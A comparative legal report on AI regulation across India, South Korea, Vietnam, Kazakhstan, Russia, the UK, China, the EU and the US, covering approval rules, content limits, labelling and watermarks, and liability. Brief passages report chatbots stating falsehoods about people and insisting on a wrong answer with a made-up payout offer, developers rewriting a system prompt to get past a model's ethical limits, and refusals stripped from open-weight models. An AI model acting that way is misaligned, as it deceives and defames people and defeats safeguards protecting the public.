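In late February 2024, a user of the social network X asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. According to MySmartPrice, Gemini answered that some people had described some of Modi's policies as fascist, without identifying them. Screenshots also showed Gemini giving more guarded answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, called the answer about Modi a direct violation of the rules for intermediaries, which are companies that carry other people's content, such as social networks and search engines.

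In an advisory on 1 March, the ministry told intermediaries and platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable models to users in India. It also asked for labels and a consent pop-up warning users that the output might be wrong, and told platforms to make sure their systems didn't discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

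The advisory didn't define "under-tested" or "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so the rule arguably covered all of them. The advisory also didn't specify what tests a company should run, how to apply for permission or when the ministry would answer. Since a company needed explicit permission, it would have been unable to go ahead if the ministry didn't reply.

It was also unclear who had to apply. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted on X that only large platforms needed permission, not startups. But the advisory was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), so a startup would have had to rely on his post for its exemption. Chandrasekhar also described permission as a kind of insurance against consumer lawsuits, but the advisory didn't offer any immunity to companies that obtained permission.

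The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. The ministry relied on its 2021 rules for intermediaries, which require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep unlawful content off their services. Those rules don't require software to be licensed, and they fit chatbots awkwardly because chatbots write their own answers. Yet the ministry warned of criminal action against companies that didn't comply, according to a news agency report in Rediff Money's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* (2024).

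A large company had good reason to obey anyway. An intermediary that neglects its duties can lose its legal protection against claims over what its users post. Google also runs YouTube in India, so losing that protection would have put far more than Gemini at risk.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer asked companies to get permission or submit a progress report. It let them offer unreliable models as long as they labelled the output as possibly wrong. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) treats the reversal as evidence of a nimble government. That seems generous, because China's regulator published a draft, took comments and softened the text before it took effect, whereas Indian companies learned of the permission rule when the ministry told them to comply. Still, a statute would have taken much longer to undo.

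The episode shows how a dispute about content can lead to an approval rule. The minister had complained about one answer on one politician, and a general election was weeks away, which the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) gives as part of the explanation. A rule against unflattering answers about the prime minister would have been hard to defend in public, whereas a rule about untested software sounds neutral and also covers embarrassing answers on other subjects. But the advisory let the ministry that had just complained about Gemini decide when a model was reliable enough, so any developer that applied would have known which kind of answer to avoid.

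Gemini's answer was one cause of the advisory, which also continued an earlier one of 26 December 2023 on misinformation and deepfakes. The earlier advisory was about telling users what content was forbidden, so the Gemini dispute is the most plausible reason the new one demanded permission.

The effect of the two weeks on Gemini is harder to judge. On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to questions about the Indian election. It might well have done this without any advisory, because it had already announced a similar restriction for American elections in December 2023.

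### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes three sets of duties, which Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls regulatory tracks. None of them requires permission to launch.

A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that its product uses it and must label the output. A company whose product is "high-impact" must also have a risk management plan, human oversight and documents showing how it met these duties. The high-impact fields include health care, hiring and lending. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists the assessment of students. The company decides whether its product falls into one of these fields, but it can ask the science ministry to confirm. The act encourages companies to get high-impact products certified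 before launch but does not require it.

The third set of duties applies to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same order of magnitude as California's threshold. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry. Officials called this the first law of its kind in the world, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The claim is debatable because the EU's duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

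The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government trade guide, advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch. The duties apply from the day of launch, but no Korean official checks their assessments beforehand.

The act does not list forbidden content, so the ministry cannot use it to punish a company for a chatbot's political opinions. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach, but it can order the company to stop or correct it only after finding a violation. A large developer could easily pay the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but an order to stop would cost it more. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

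### Vietnam's notification and certification rules

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, comes closer to approval. Providers must classify a system as low, medium or high risk before putting it into use, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation from the government's news portal. Medium risk covers systems that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. A general chatbot for the public would probably be medium risk.

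A company that wants to open such a chatbot in Hanoi writes a file describing the system's purpose, users, main input data and safeguards, then notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national portal. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation, so the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the file. In Guangzhou, the same company would have to hand over test accounts and satisfy two levels of government. The Vietnamese ministry also offers an optional classification tool, and index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* notes that the implementing decree expressly says the tool creates no approval procedure.

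The portal was late, so companies that wanted to comply on time had nowhere to send their notifications. Tilleke & Gibbins, a law firm with offices in Vietnam, wrote in early June that the portal had not launched and that the government had announced no formal alternative.

The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, which can't go into service without a conformity assessment. Providers may assess most of these systems themselves. The others need a certificate from an outside body, so the law does require permission for them, though the body that grants it may be private.

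The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines which AI systems count as high-risk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 entries, 31 of them about transport. The list does not include general chatbots. The makers of some surgical robots may assess their own products, but a robot that treats patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment needs an outside certificate. So does a system that automatically cuts off benefits under Vietnam's policies for ethnic minorities.

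Two entries come close to content review. One covers tools that teach the school curriculum on a large scale from uncontrolled data sources. The other covers systems that decide, without an official's approval, whether to accept or reject information about ethnic affairs and religion. Both allow self-assessment. The assessment covers areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and does not include a bank of political questions like China's.

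None of this has had much practical effect yet. Providers of listed systems that were running before 15 August 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Providers of systems that start running within six months after that date also have until March 2027.

Officials can still act against a system over its content after launch. Article 7 bans developing or providing AI to create falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. Officials can also demand that a company suspend or recall its system after a serious incident, which is defined to include a risk of significant harm to public order. A government that disliked a chatbot's answers could probably use one of these provisions against it. Officials can also suspend a system if the provider classified it dishonestly.

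The AI law allows for administrative penalties, prosecution and compensation, but leaves the government to set the amounts. A decree on the digital technology industry caps fines for organisations at 200 million dong, less than $8,000, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The decree applies from 22 December 2026, and Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists AI violations among the subjects the decree covers. If this cap applies to breaches of the AI law, suspension is a much greater threat to a foreign developer than a fine.

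### Kazakhstan's ban on unlawful output

Kazakhstan's law addresses content more directly and requires less before launch. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, does not require anyone to register a system or apply for permission. The owner classifies its own system by risk, keeps documents, manages risks and lets users read the user agreement before they start.

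But Article 17 prohibits creating or operating systems with any of seven "functional capabilities", and the seventh is creating and distributing results that Kazakh law prohibits. Read literally, this would ban nearly every general chatbot, because a determined user can get almost any language model to write something unlawful. It makes more sense to read it as banning only systems built for that purpose, but the article contains no such limit. Other articles require output to comply with Kazakh law and make the system's owner or holder responsible for compliance. An owner who finds a risk that the system has a banned capability must act immediately, if necessary by shutting it down.

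Outsiders check for these capabilities only during an audit. Ministries and other agencies publish lists of trusted high-risk systems, and an owner who wants a system listed must have it audited. Listing is optional, according to AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*. Khamidullina adds that an audit is compulsory for high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure. So auditors look for unlawful output mainly in systems such as those that help run essential services, while a public chatbot can launch without an audit even though it is far more likely to produce illegal output.

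According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, a new article in Kazakhstan's code of administrative offences punishes owners and users who don't disclose that content came from AI, and those whose use of AI causes harm. Neither offence involves launching without approval.

### Russia's abandoned "trusted" models

Russia has adopted a law on AI, but its rules on trusted models appeared only in drafts. A version published for consultation in spring 2026 would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could violate Russian law. It would also have required federal security bodies to check trusted models, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. By May, the draft allowed a model to become trusted only if it was entered in a special state register (www1.ru, 2026). Trusted models were meant for government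 systems and critical infrastructure, so the draft did not require a licence for every public chatbot.

In June the government rewrote the bill. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the new version dropped the trusted category and covered only large foundation models, the general models that companies use to build other products. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July. The law firm Denuo (2026) says the adopted text also lacks the earlier ban on cross-border AI. A presidential council on civil law had criticised the original bill for contradicting the Civil Code.

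Russia has kept a status for "sovereign" and "national" models. Russian companies can obtain it if they process requests and store data in Russia, among other conditions. The status is a way to favour domestic models in important sectors, and developers can release a model without it. Strict conditions would have excluded much of the local industry, since almost all of Russia's major models build on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

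The details may still change. The law has only 13 articles, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expected the first implementing rules in autumn 2026. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), developers' obligations and the government's powers over how models are used begin on 1 March 2027. If officials then require domestic models for certain work, a foreign developer will be excluded from that work whatever content its model generates.

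### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

No UK law makes developers wait for government test results before releasing a model. The government's AI Security Institute can test models thoroughly, and it evaluates them before and after release in voluntary collaboration with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a test finds problems, the institute can tell the developer and other parts of the government, but it can't block the release.

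Critics want to connect the tests to a regulator. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but didn't rule out legislation, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports.

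Developers now have an incentive to show the institute unfinished models and discuss problems openly, because nothing they reveal can directly stop a launch. Compulsion might weaken that incentive. But under the voluntary system, a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. The American experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that an official request can delay a release even without a licensing law, but Britain has less leverage over companies based in the United States.

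In May 2026, a minister told the House of Commons that Britain's Crime and Policing Act allows the government to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Those requirements govern how a service operates and don't require approval before it launches.

### The jurisdictions compared

The last column of the table covers the power to stop a product before its public release. Most of these governments also have some power to act afterwards.

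| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who decides on release? | Is content a ground for refusal? | Can the state block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, filing | Public service with its own or a fine-tuned model | National internet regulator, after a provincial review | Yes, including political content | Yes |
| EU, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the market, with more duties above $10^{25}$ operations | Developer | No, apart from systemic risks such as mass manipulation | Not routinely; powers before release are in dispute |
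| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Listed use or regulated product | Developer, or an outside assessor for some | No | An outside assessor can, for some systems |
| United States, federal | Cyber capability above a secret threshold | Developer, formally | No | No licensing law, but officials delayed one launch by asking |
| India, 1 to 15 March 2024 | "Under-tested" or unreliable model | IT ministry | Not stated, though a political answer set off the rule | Claimed, with doubtful legal force |
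| India, since 15 March 2024 | Unreliable model | Developer, with a label | No | No approval step |
| South Korea | Generative AI, high-impact use, or training above $10^{26}$ operations | Developer | No | No approval step |
| Vietnam | Medium- or high-risk system | Provider, or an outside certifier for some high-risk systems | No, but the law bans seriously harmful fake content | An outside certifier can, for some systems |
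| Kazakhstan | Operating an AI system | Owner | The law bans unlawful output, but nobody reviews a chatbot first | No general approval step |
| Russia | Application for sovereign or national status | Developer; the state controls only the status | No | No, but it may reserve some uses for domestic models |
| United Kingdom | Agreement with the AI Security Institute | Developer | No | No |

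## What output rules and labels apply across jurisdictions?

A country may regulate what a chatbot produces even if it doesn't require approval before launch. These rules, called output standards here, limit what generated content may contain or require a label on it. China has the longest list of forbidden content. The EU bans a few outputs and uses, and the US federal government sets political conditions only for the models it buys. China, the EU, India and South Korea require labels on realistic AI-generated video, but they differ on who is responsible for labeling it.

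### Limits on content

China's content rules apply to everything a public chatbot generates, and the standard for its security assessment divides forbidden content into 31 risks. The forbidden content includes opinions that are lawful in many other countries. If a user asks for a speech calling for the end of one-party rule, a Chinese provider must prevent its model from writing it. The EU's AI Act does not prohibit a European provider from letting its model write the speech.

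The act leaves most questions about illegal content to other EU laws and to national law. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. The act itself bans offering or using an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal or deceptive techniques, or that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, if significant harm is likely. A chatbot that praises a political party would normally be lawful, but one built to persuade confused pensioners to hand over their savings would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's help desk expects these bans to require safeguards while a company is still designing an AI agent.

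Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. This ban, added by the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Earlier EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews.

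Many general image generators are capable of producing such pictures, so the law doesn't ban the capability. A provider breaks the rule in two cases:

1. The system's purpose is to generate the banned material.
2. The system foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

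An image generator without safeguards can therefore be illegal even if its developer never intended it to make the banned material. If the safeguards are good, the generator doesn't become illegal because one user got around them. A user breaks the rule only by trying to make the banned material.

The law's preamble lists refusal training as a possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, filtering and detecting abuse. The EU thus comes close to telling developers what a model should refuse, though they may use other methods that work. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The law sets no pass mark like China's 95%.

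Open-weight models are the hard case because a skilled person can quickly remove their refusals by fine-tuning. The developer isn't responsible for the result if the fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification", a phrase the law doesn't define. Under the law, the measures a developer takes after learning of misuse only have to be reasonable for the way it released the system, including as open source.

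*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a missing AI mark is 15 million euros or 3%.

### What the US government will buy

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it is nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless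 the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. For example, a federal employee could still ask for arguments for a higher minimum wage.

People disagree about what is neutral, and the order reflects one side of that disagreement. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) reports that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of a social agenda that models shouldn't incorporate. A developer whose model defends such programmes when asked for its opinion could lose a contract, even if the developer considers the answer balanced.

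Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance also directs them to modify existing contracts (GovExec, 2025). The Department of Energy (2026) told its procurement staff about the requirements in May 2026. Companies that want federal contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

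A purchasing condition differs from a ban because a company can ignore it and still sell the same model to everyone else. The company pays no fine, though it may lose federal business. Under the order, a supplier that breaches its contract may have to pay the cost of removing its model. The Constitution also gives the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An agency may specify the content of a training manual it orders, and it can probably do the same for a chatbot its staff will use.

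This freedom has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health organisations to adopt its views on prostitution in return for funding, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A demand that a supplier also change the political answers of its public chatbot would be open to the same objection.

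The condition may affect the public chatbot anyway, because training is expensive and a company will usually prefer to sell one model to all its customers. A developer could give federal users different standing instructions at little cost, but the neutrality principle concerns judgments the developer intentionally built in, and instructions may not fully hide what the model learned in training. A company that must measure bias and show the results to a large customer also has a good reason to train for a better score.

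OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November that compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. Both companies had been working on political bias before the order, so it is hard to know how much the order contributed.

### Visible labels and hidden marks

Labelling laws use visible labels, which show viewers that AI made the content, and hidden marks, which let software detect this. A hidden mark may be metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself. Metadata is easy to read but also easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark is more likely to survive, but reading it usually requires the developer's detector.

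China requires both labels that people can see or hear and labels in the file's metadata. Its labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 took effect on 1 September 2025. Services whose output could confuse people must add a visible or audible label. On an image or video, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, and a video must show the label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". The file's metadata must identify the content as AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

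Chinese platforms must also check uploaded files. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act splits transparency duties between the provider of an AI system and its deployer, the person or organisation that uses it professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties. Providers of chatbots must let people know that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must add a machine-readable mark to their output and provide a way to detect it. Deployers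 must visibly label deepfakes. They must also visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

"Deepfake" has a broader meaning in this law than in everyday speech. The content has to resemble "existing" people, objects, places or events, but the Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic but fictional influencer can therefore count, as can an advertising picture that makes a product look better than it is, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't.

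A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. It calls for at least two types of machine-readable mark in most cases, according to the law firm PLMJ, but only one for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Signatories also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, according to the media standards body IPTC. By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta also signed, though it had refused to sign the EU's earlier code for general-purpose models. Companies that don't sign have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

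Text is the hardest content to mark. According to Uuk, Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text without adding hidden characters or anything that identifies the user. The watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses, and critics argued that this must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

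A simple published method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, makes it clear why length matters. Before each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens, and the model leans towards the favoured ones. If the halves are equal, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be favoured by chance. Suppose the watermark raises this to 60%. The probability that an unmarked text of *T* tokens looks just as suspicious is

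$$P=\sum_{k\ge 0.6T}\binom{T}{k}\,2^{-T}$$

This is about 10% for 50 tokens and 0.3% for 200. To mark a short text reliably, the developer would have to influence the word choice much more strongly, which readers might notice. Even in a long text, thorough paraphrasing can remove the watermark.

India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover only audio and visual content that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Companies whose tools generate such content must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They must also take reasonable technical measures to stop their tools from making child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and false documents. A draft from October 2025 would have required the visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that minimum.

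The labelling duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act depends on how realistic the output is. A machine-readable mark can be enough for an ordinary drawing if the service also informs the user. For realistic sound, images and video, people must be able to recognise the label clearly, though in artistic works it may be placed where it doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

### One video in four jurisdictions

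Suppose an advertising agency uses an online AI generator to make a 30-second video of a famous actress recommending a skin cream. She has consented, and the agency posts the video on a large social network in all four jurisdictions.

In China, the provider of an AI video generator must put a visible label on each video it generates. On a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel video, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own labelling duties and then keep a record for at least six months. Users must declare that a video is AI-generated when they post it, and the social network reads the video's metadata and adds its own notice.

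In the EU, the generator's provider adds the hidden marks, but the agency is responsible for the visible label. The agency can't rely on those marks, because viewers don't see them. The label has to appear at the start, and again later if people are likely to join partway through. The cosmetics company isn't a deployer if it ordered the advertisement and left the use of AI to the agency. The social network isn't a deployer either, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

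In India, the provider adds both the visible label and the metadata, and it must not let users remove them. Because the network has more than five million registered users in the country, it must ask the agency whether AI made the video, check the answer with technical tools and show a label. In South Korea, only the provider has to label the video. The AI Basic Act treats the agency as a user, and users have no labelling duty.

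The differences matter more once someone copies the video. Suppose a fan records it from a screen, which loses the metadata, then crops out the label and reposts it for fun. In China the fan should still declare that AI made the video, and the network should label it as suspected AI content if it finds traces of AI generation. An Indian network has to ask the fan whether AI made the video and check the answer. In the EU the fan has no labelling duty, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so whether viewers learn that AI made the video depends largely on whether the watermark survived and whether the network looks for it. The Korean act imposes no duty on anyone when the fan reposts the video.

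A label does not make unlawful content lawful in any of these places. The Commission's guidelines state that platforms should ignore the label when deciding whether content is illegal. If the actress had not consented to the advertisement, the agency could not use the correct label on its video as a defence.

### What a test can check before release

Labels that the generator adds automatically are the easiest to test. An examiner can generate some videos and measure the label's characters to check whether they meet China's 5% rule, while two examiners might disagree about whether an Indian label is "prominent". Chinese providers must also submit information about their labelling during the algorithm filing and the security assessment, so officials can examine it before launch.

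Hidden marks need a larger test. The EU requires them to be reliable under normal conditions and robust against common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible. An examiner could generate 1,000 videos, compress, crop and re-record them, and run the detector on the results. If it recognises all 1,000, the true failure rate for this kind of damage is probably below 0.3%. The examiner also has to run the detector on genuine videos to measure how often it wrongly flags them. These tests don't show how well the mark will resist removal tools written later.

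Other rules depend on what people do with the system, so a test before release can check only part of them.

| Rule | Testable before release | Visible only in use |
|---|---|---|
| China's forbidden content | Answers to sample questions | Answers about new events or in new wording |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Whether safeguards stop known kinds of request | Whether the provider corrects reported misuse |
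| EU ban on manipulation | Obviously manipulative design | Changes in people's behaviour and the resulting harm |
| US "truth-seeking" | Answers to factual questions | Accuracy in an agency's daily work |
| US "ideological neutrality" | Answers to matching requests from opposite sides | Bias in tasks that nobody thought to test |
| Labels and marks from the generator | Size, wording, detection after editing | Removal by users |
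| Labels from publishers and platforms | Whether the tools for labelling exist | Whether anyone uses them |

The American neutrality rule also bans *intentional* bias, but an agency can't establish intent from test answers. A model may favor one side because its developer wanted it to or because of the texts it learned from. The agency would need documents about the training to tell the difference.

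A developer that tests whether its model can generate child abuse material will produce an illegal image if the test gets past the safeguards. The Omnibus permits such tests where national law provides a defence for legitimate work, so the developer has to check the law of each country where its testers are based.

Consent is even harder to check, because an explicit image of an adult who agreed to it can be identical to one of an adult who didn't. The EU therefore expects a service meant for intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and proving consent. An examiner can check before launch that the service asks for consent, but not whether the person who later clicks "I agree" is the person in the photograph.

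## Who is liable for what a model says?

Victims can sue a developer over what its model generates, regulators can fine the developer, and in China a trial court has sentenced two developers to prison. Users have much weaker claims when a model wrongly refuses to help them. In China, the EU and the United States, they mostly have to rely on their contract with the company, which might get them a refund. Passing an approval test can help a developer defend itself, but it doesn't give the developer immunity in any of the three.

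### China: fines and prison

Chinese internet law holds producers of content to stricter duties than platforms that carry other people's content. Under the Interim Measures, a chatbot's provider counts as a producer, so a user's request for forbidden text is not enough alone to excuse the provider.

The fines come mainly from the Cybersecurity Law, and amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised them. The maximum for an operator that fails to stop prohibited content rose from 500,000 yuan to 2 million yuan in serious cases and 10 million (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious. The managers responsible can each be fined up to 1 million yuan. Officials can also suspend the business or close the app, which would cost a large company far more than the fine.

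Legislators wrote this provision for users' posts, so a provider could argue that it doesn't apply to text that a model writes for one person. But the Interim Measures refer to the same law for penalties, and a company that needs the regulator's consent for its next product has good reason not to make that argument. The amendments also added an article on AI, though Legal 500 notes that it contains no detailed duties for companies.

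The most severe penalty so far came under criminal law. Two developers launched Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, in 2023. When police detained them in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). A Shanghai district court relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618, or 29%. The share for the whole service may have been lower, since people who wanted sexual content were probably more likely to pay. In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

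It is debatable who produced this material. The users typed the requests, and the underlying model came from an overseas company, as China Daily reports. But the trial court found that the defendants had written and modified the system prompt, the app's standing instructions, to get around the model's ethical limits, according to HaystackID. A developer whose safeguards merely fail is in a better legal position, because this verdict depended on the defendants' deliberate conduct. The appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to get expert opinions on the technology (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). As far as is publicly known, it has not ruled yet.

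### Chinese courts on copyright and mistakes

In civil cases, Chinese courts mostly ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Two of the copyright rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI platform liable because users could get pictures of Ultraman by typing his name (Ma, Xu and Wu 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). The damages were only 10,000 yuan, but the court also told the company to stop ordinary requests from producing such pictures, for example by filtering keywords.

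In the other case, users of a Hangzhou platform uploaded Ultraman pictures to train models that generated new ones. The platform lost at trial and again on appeal in December 2024, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The courts treated it as a contributor to its users' infringement because it profited from their activity without taking reasonable measures against the infringement. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese courts expect less of a platform with limited control.

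Courts have been more lenient about factual mistakes. In 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that a chatbot can't make a promise on its provider's behalf. It also held that generative AI is a service, not a product, so the strict rules for defective products don't apply and the user has to prove fault. The court found that the provider had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's normal methods to improve accuracy, and that the user had suffered no real loss.

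The court added that providers have a stricter duty to review illegal content. A company that has the resources to fix only one problem will therefore work on illegal answers before inaccurate ones.

A provider can still lose a case over a false statement about someone other than the user. Legal 500 describes a case in which a court held a platform liable for defamation after its AI search function generated false information. The two rulings are compatible because on-screen warnings may protect a user who reads them but do little for another person whose reputation is damaged.

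### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. The new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.

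The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, but not to one that falsely calls a user a thief.

Even the first case is uncertain, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice heard a claim from a reader of an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The reader's skin reacted badly, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will say that a chatbot's advice is information too. The claimant can answer that a newspaper is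 only the medium for its advice, whereas a chatbot is built to generate answers. The claimant's argument seems better, at least if the dangerous answer resulted from how the developer trained the model, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided the question.

A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Claims over discrimination or reputation therefore still depend largely on each country's own law.

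### False statements about people in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint against OpenAI on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and included true details such as his home town.

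An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person. If so, the easiest way to comply with an accuracy rule is to refuse questions about anyone who complains. Neither complaint is known to have led to a fine.

German courts have acted faster. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement.

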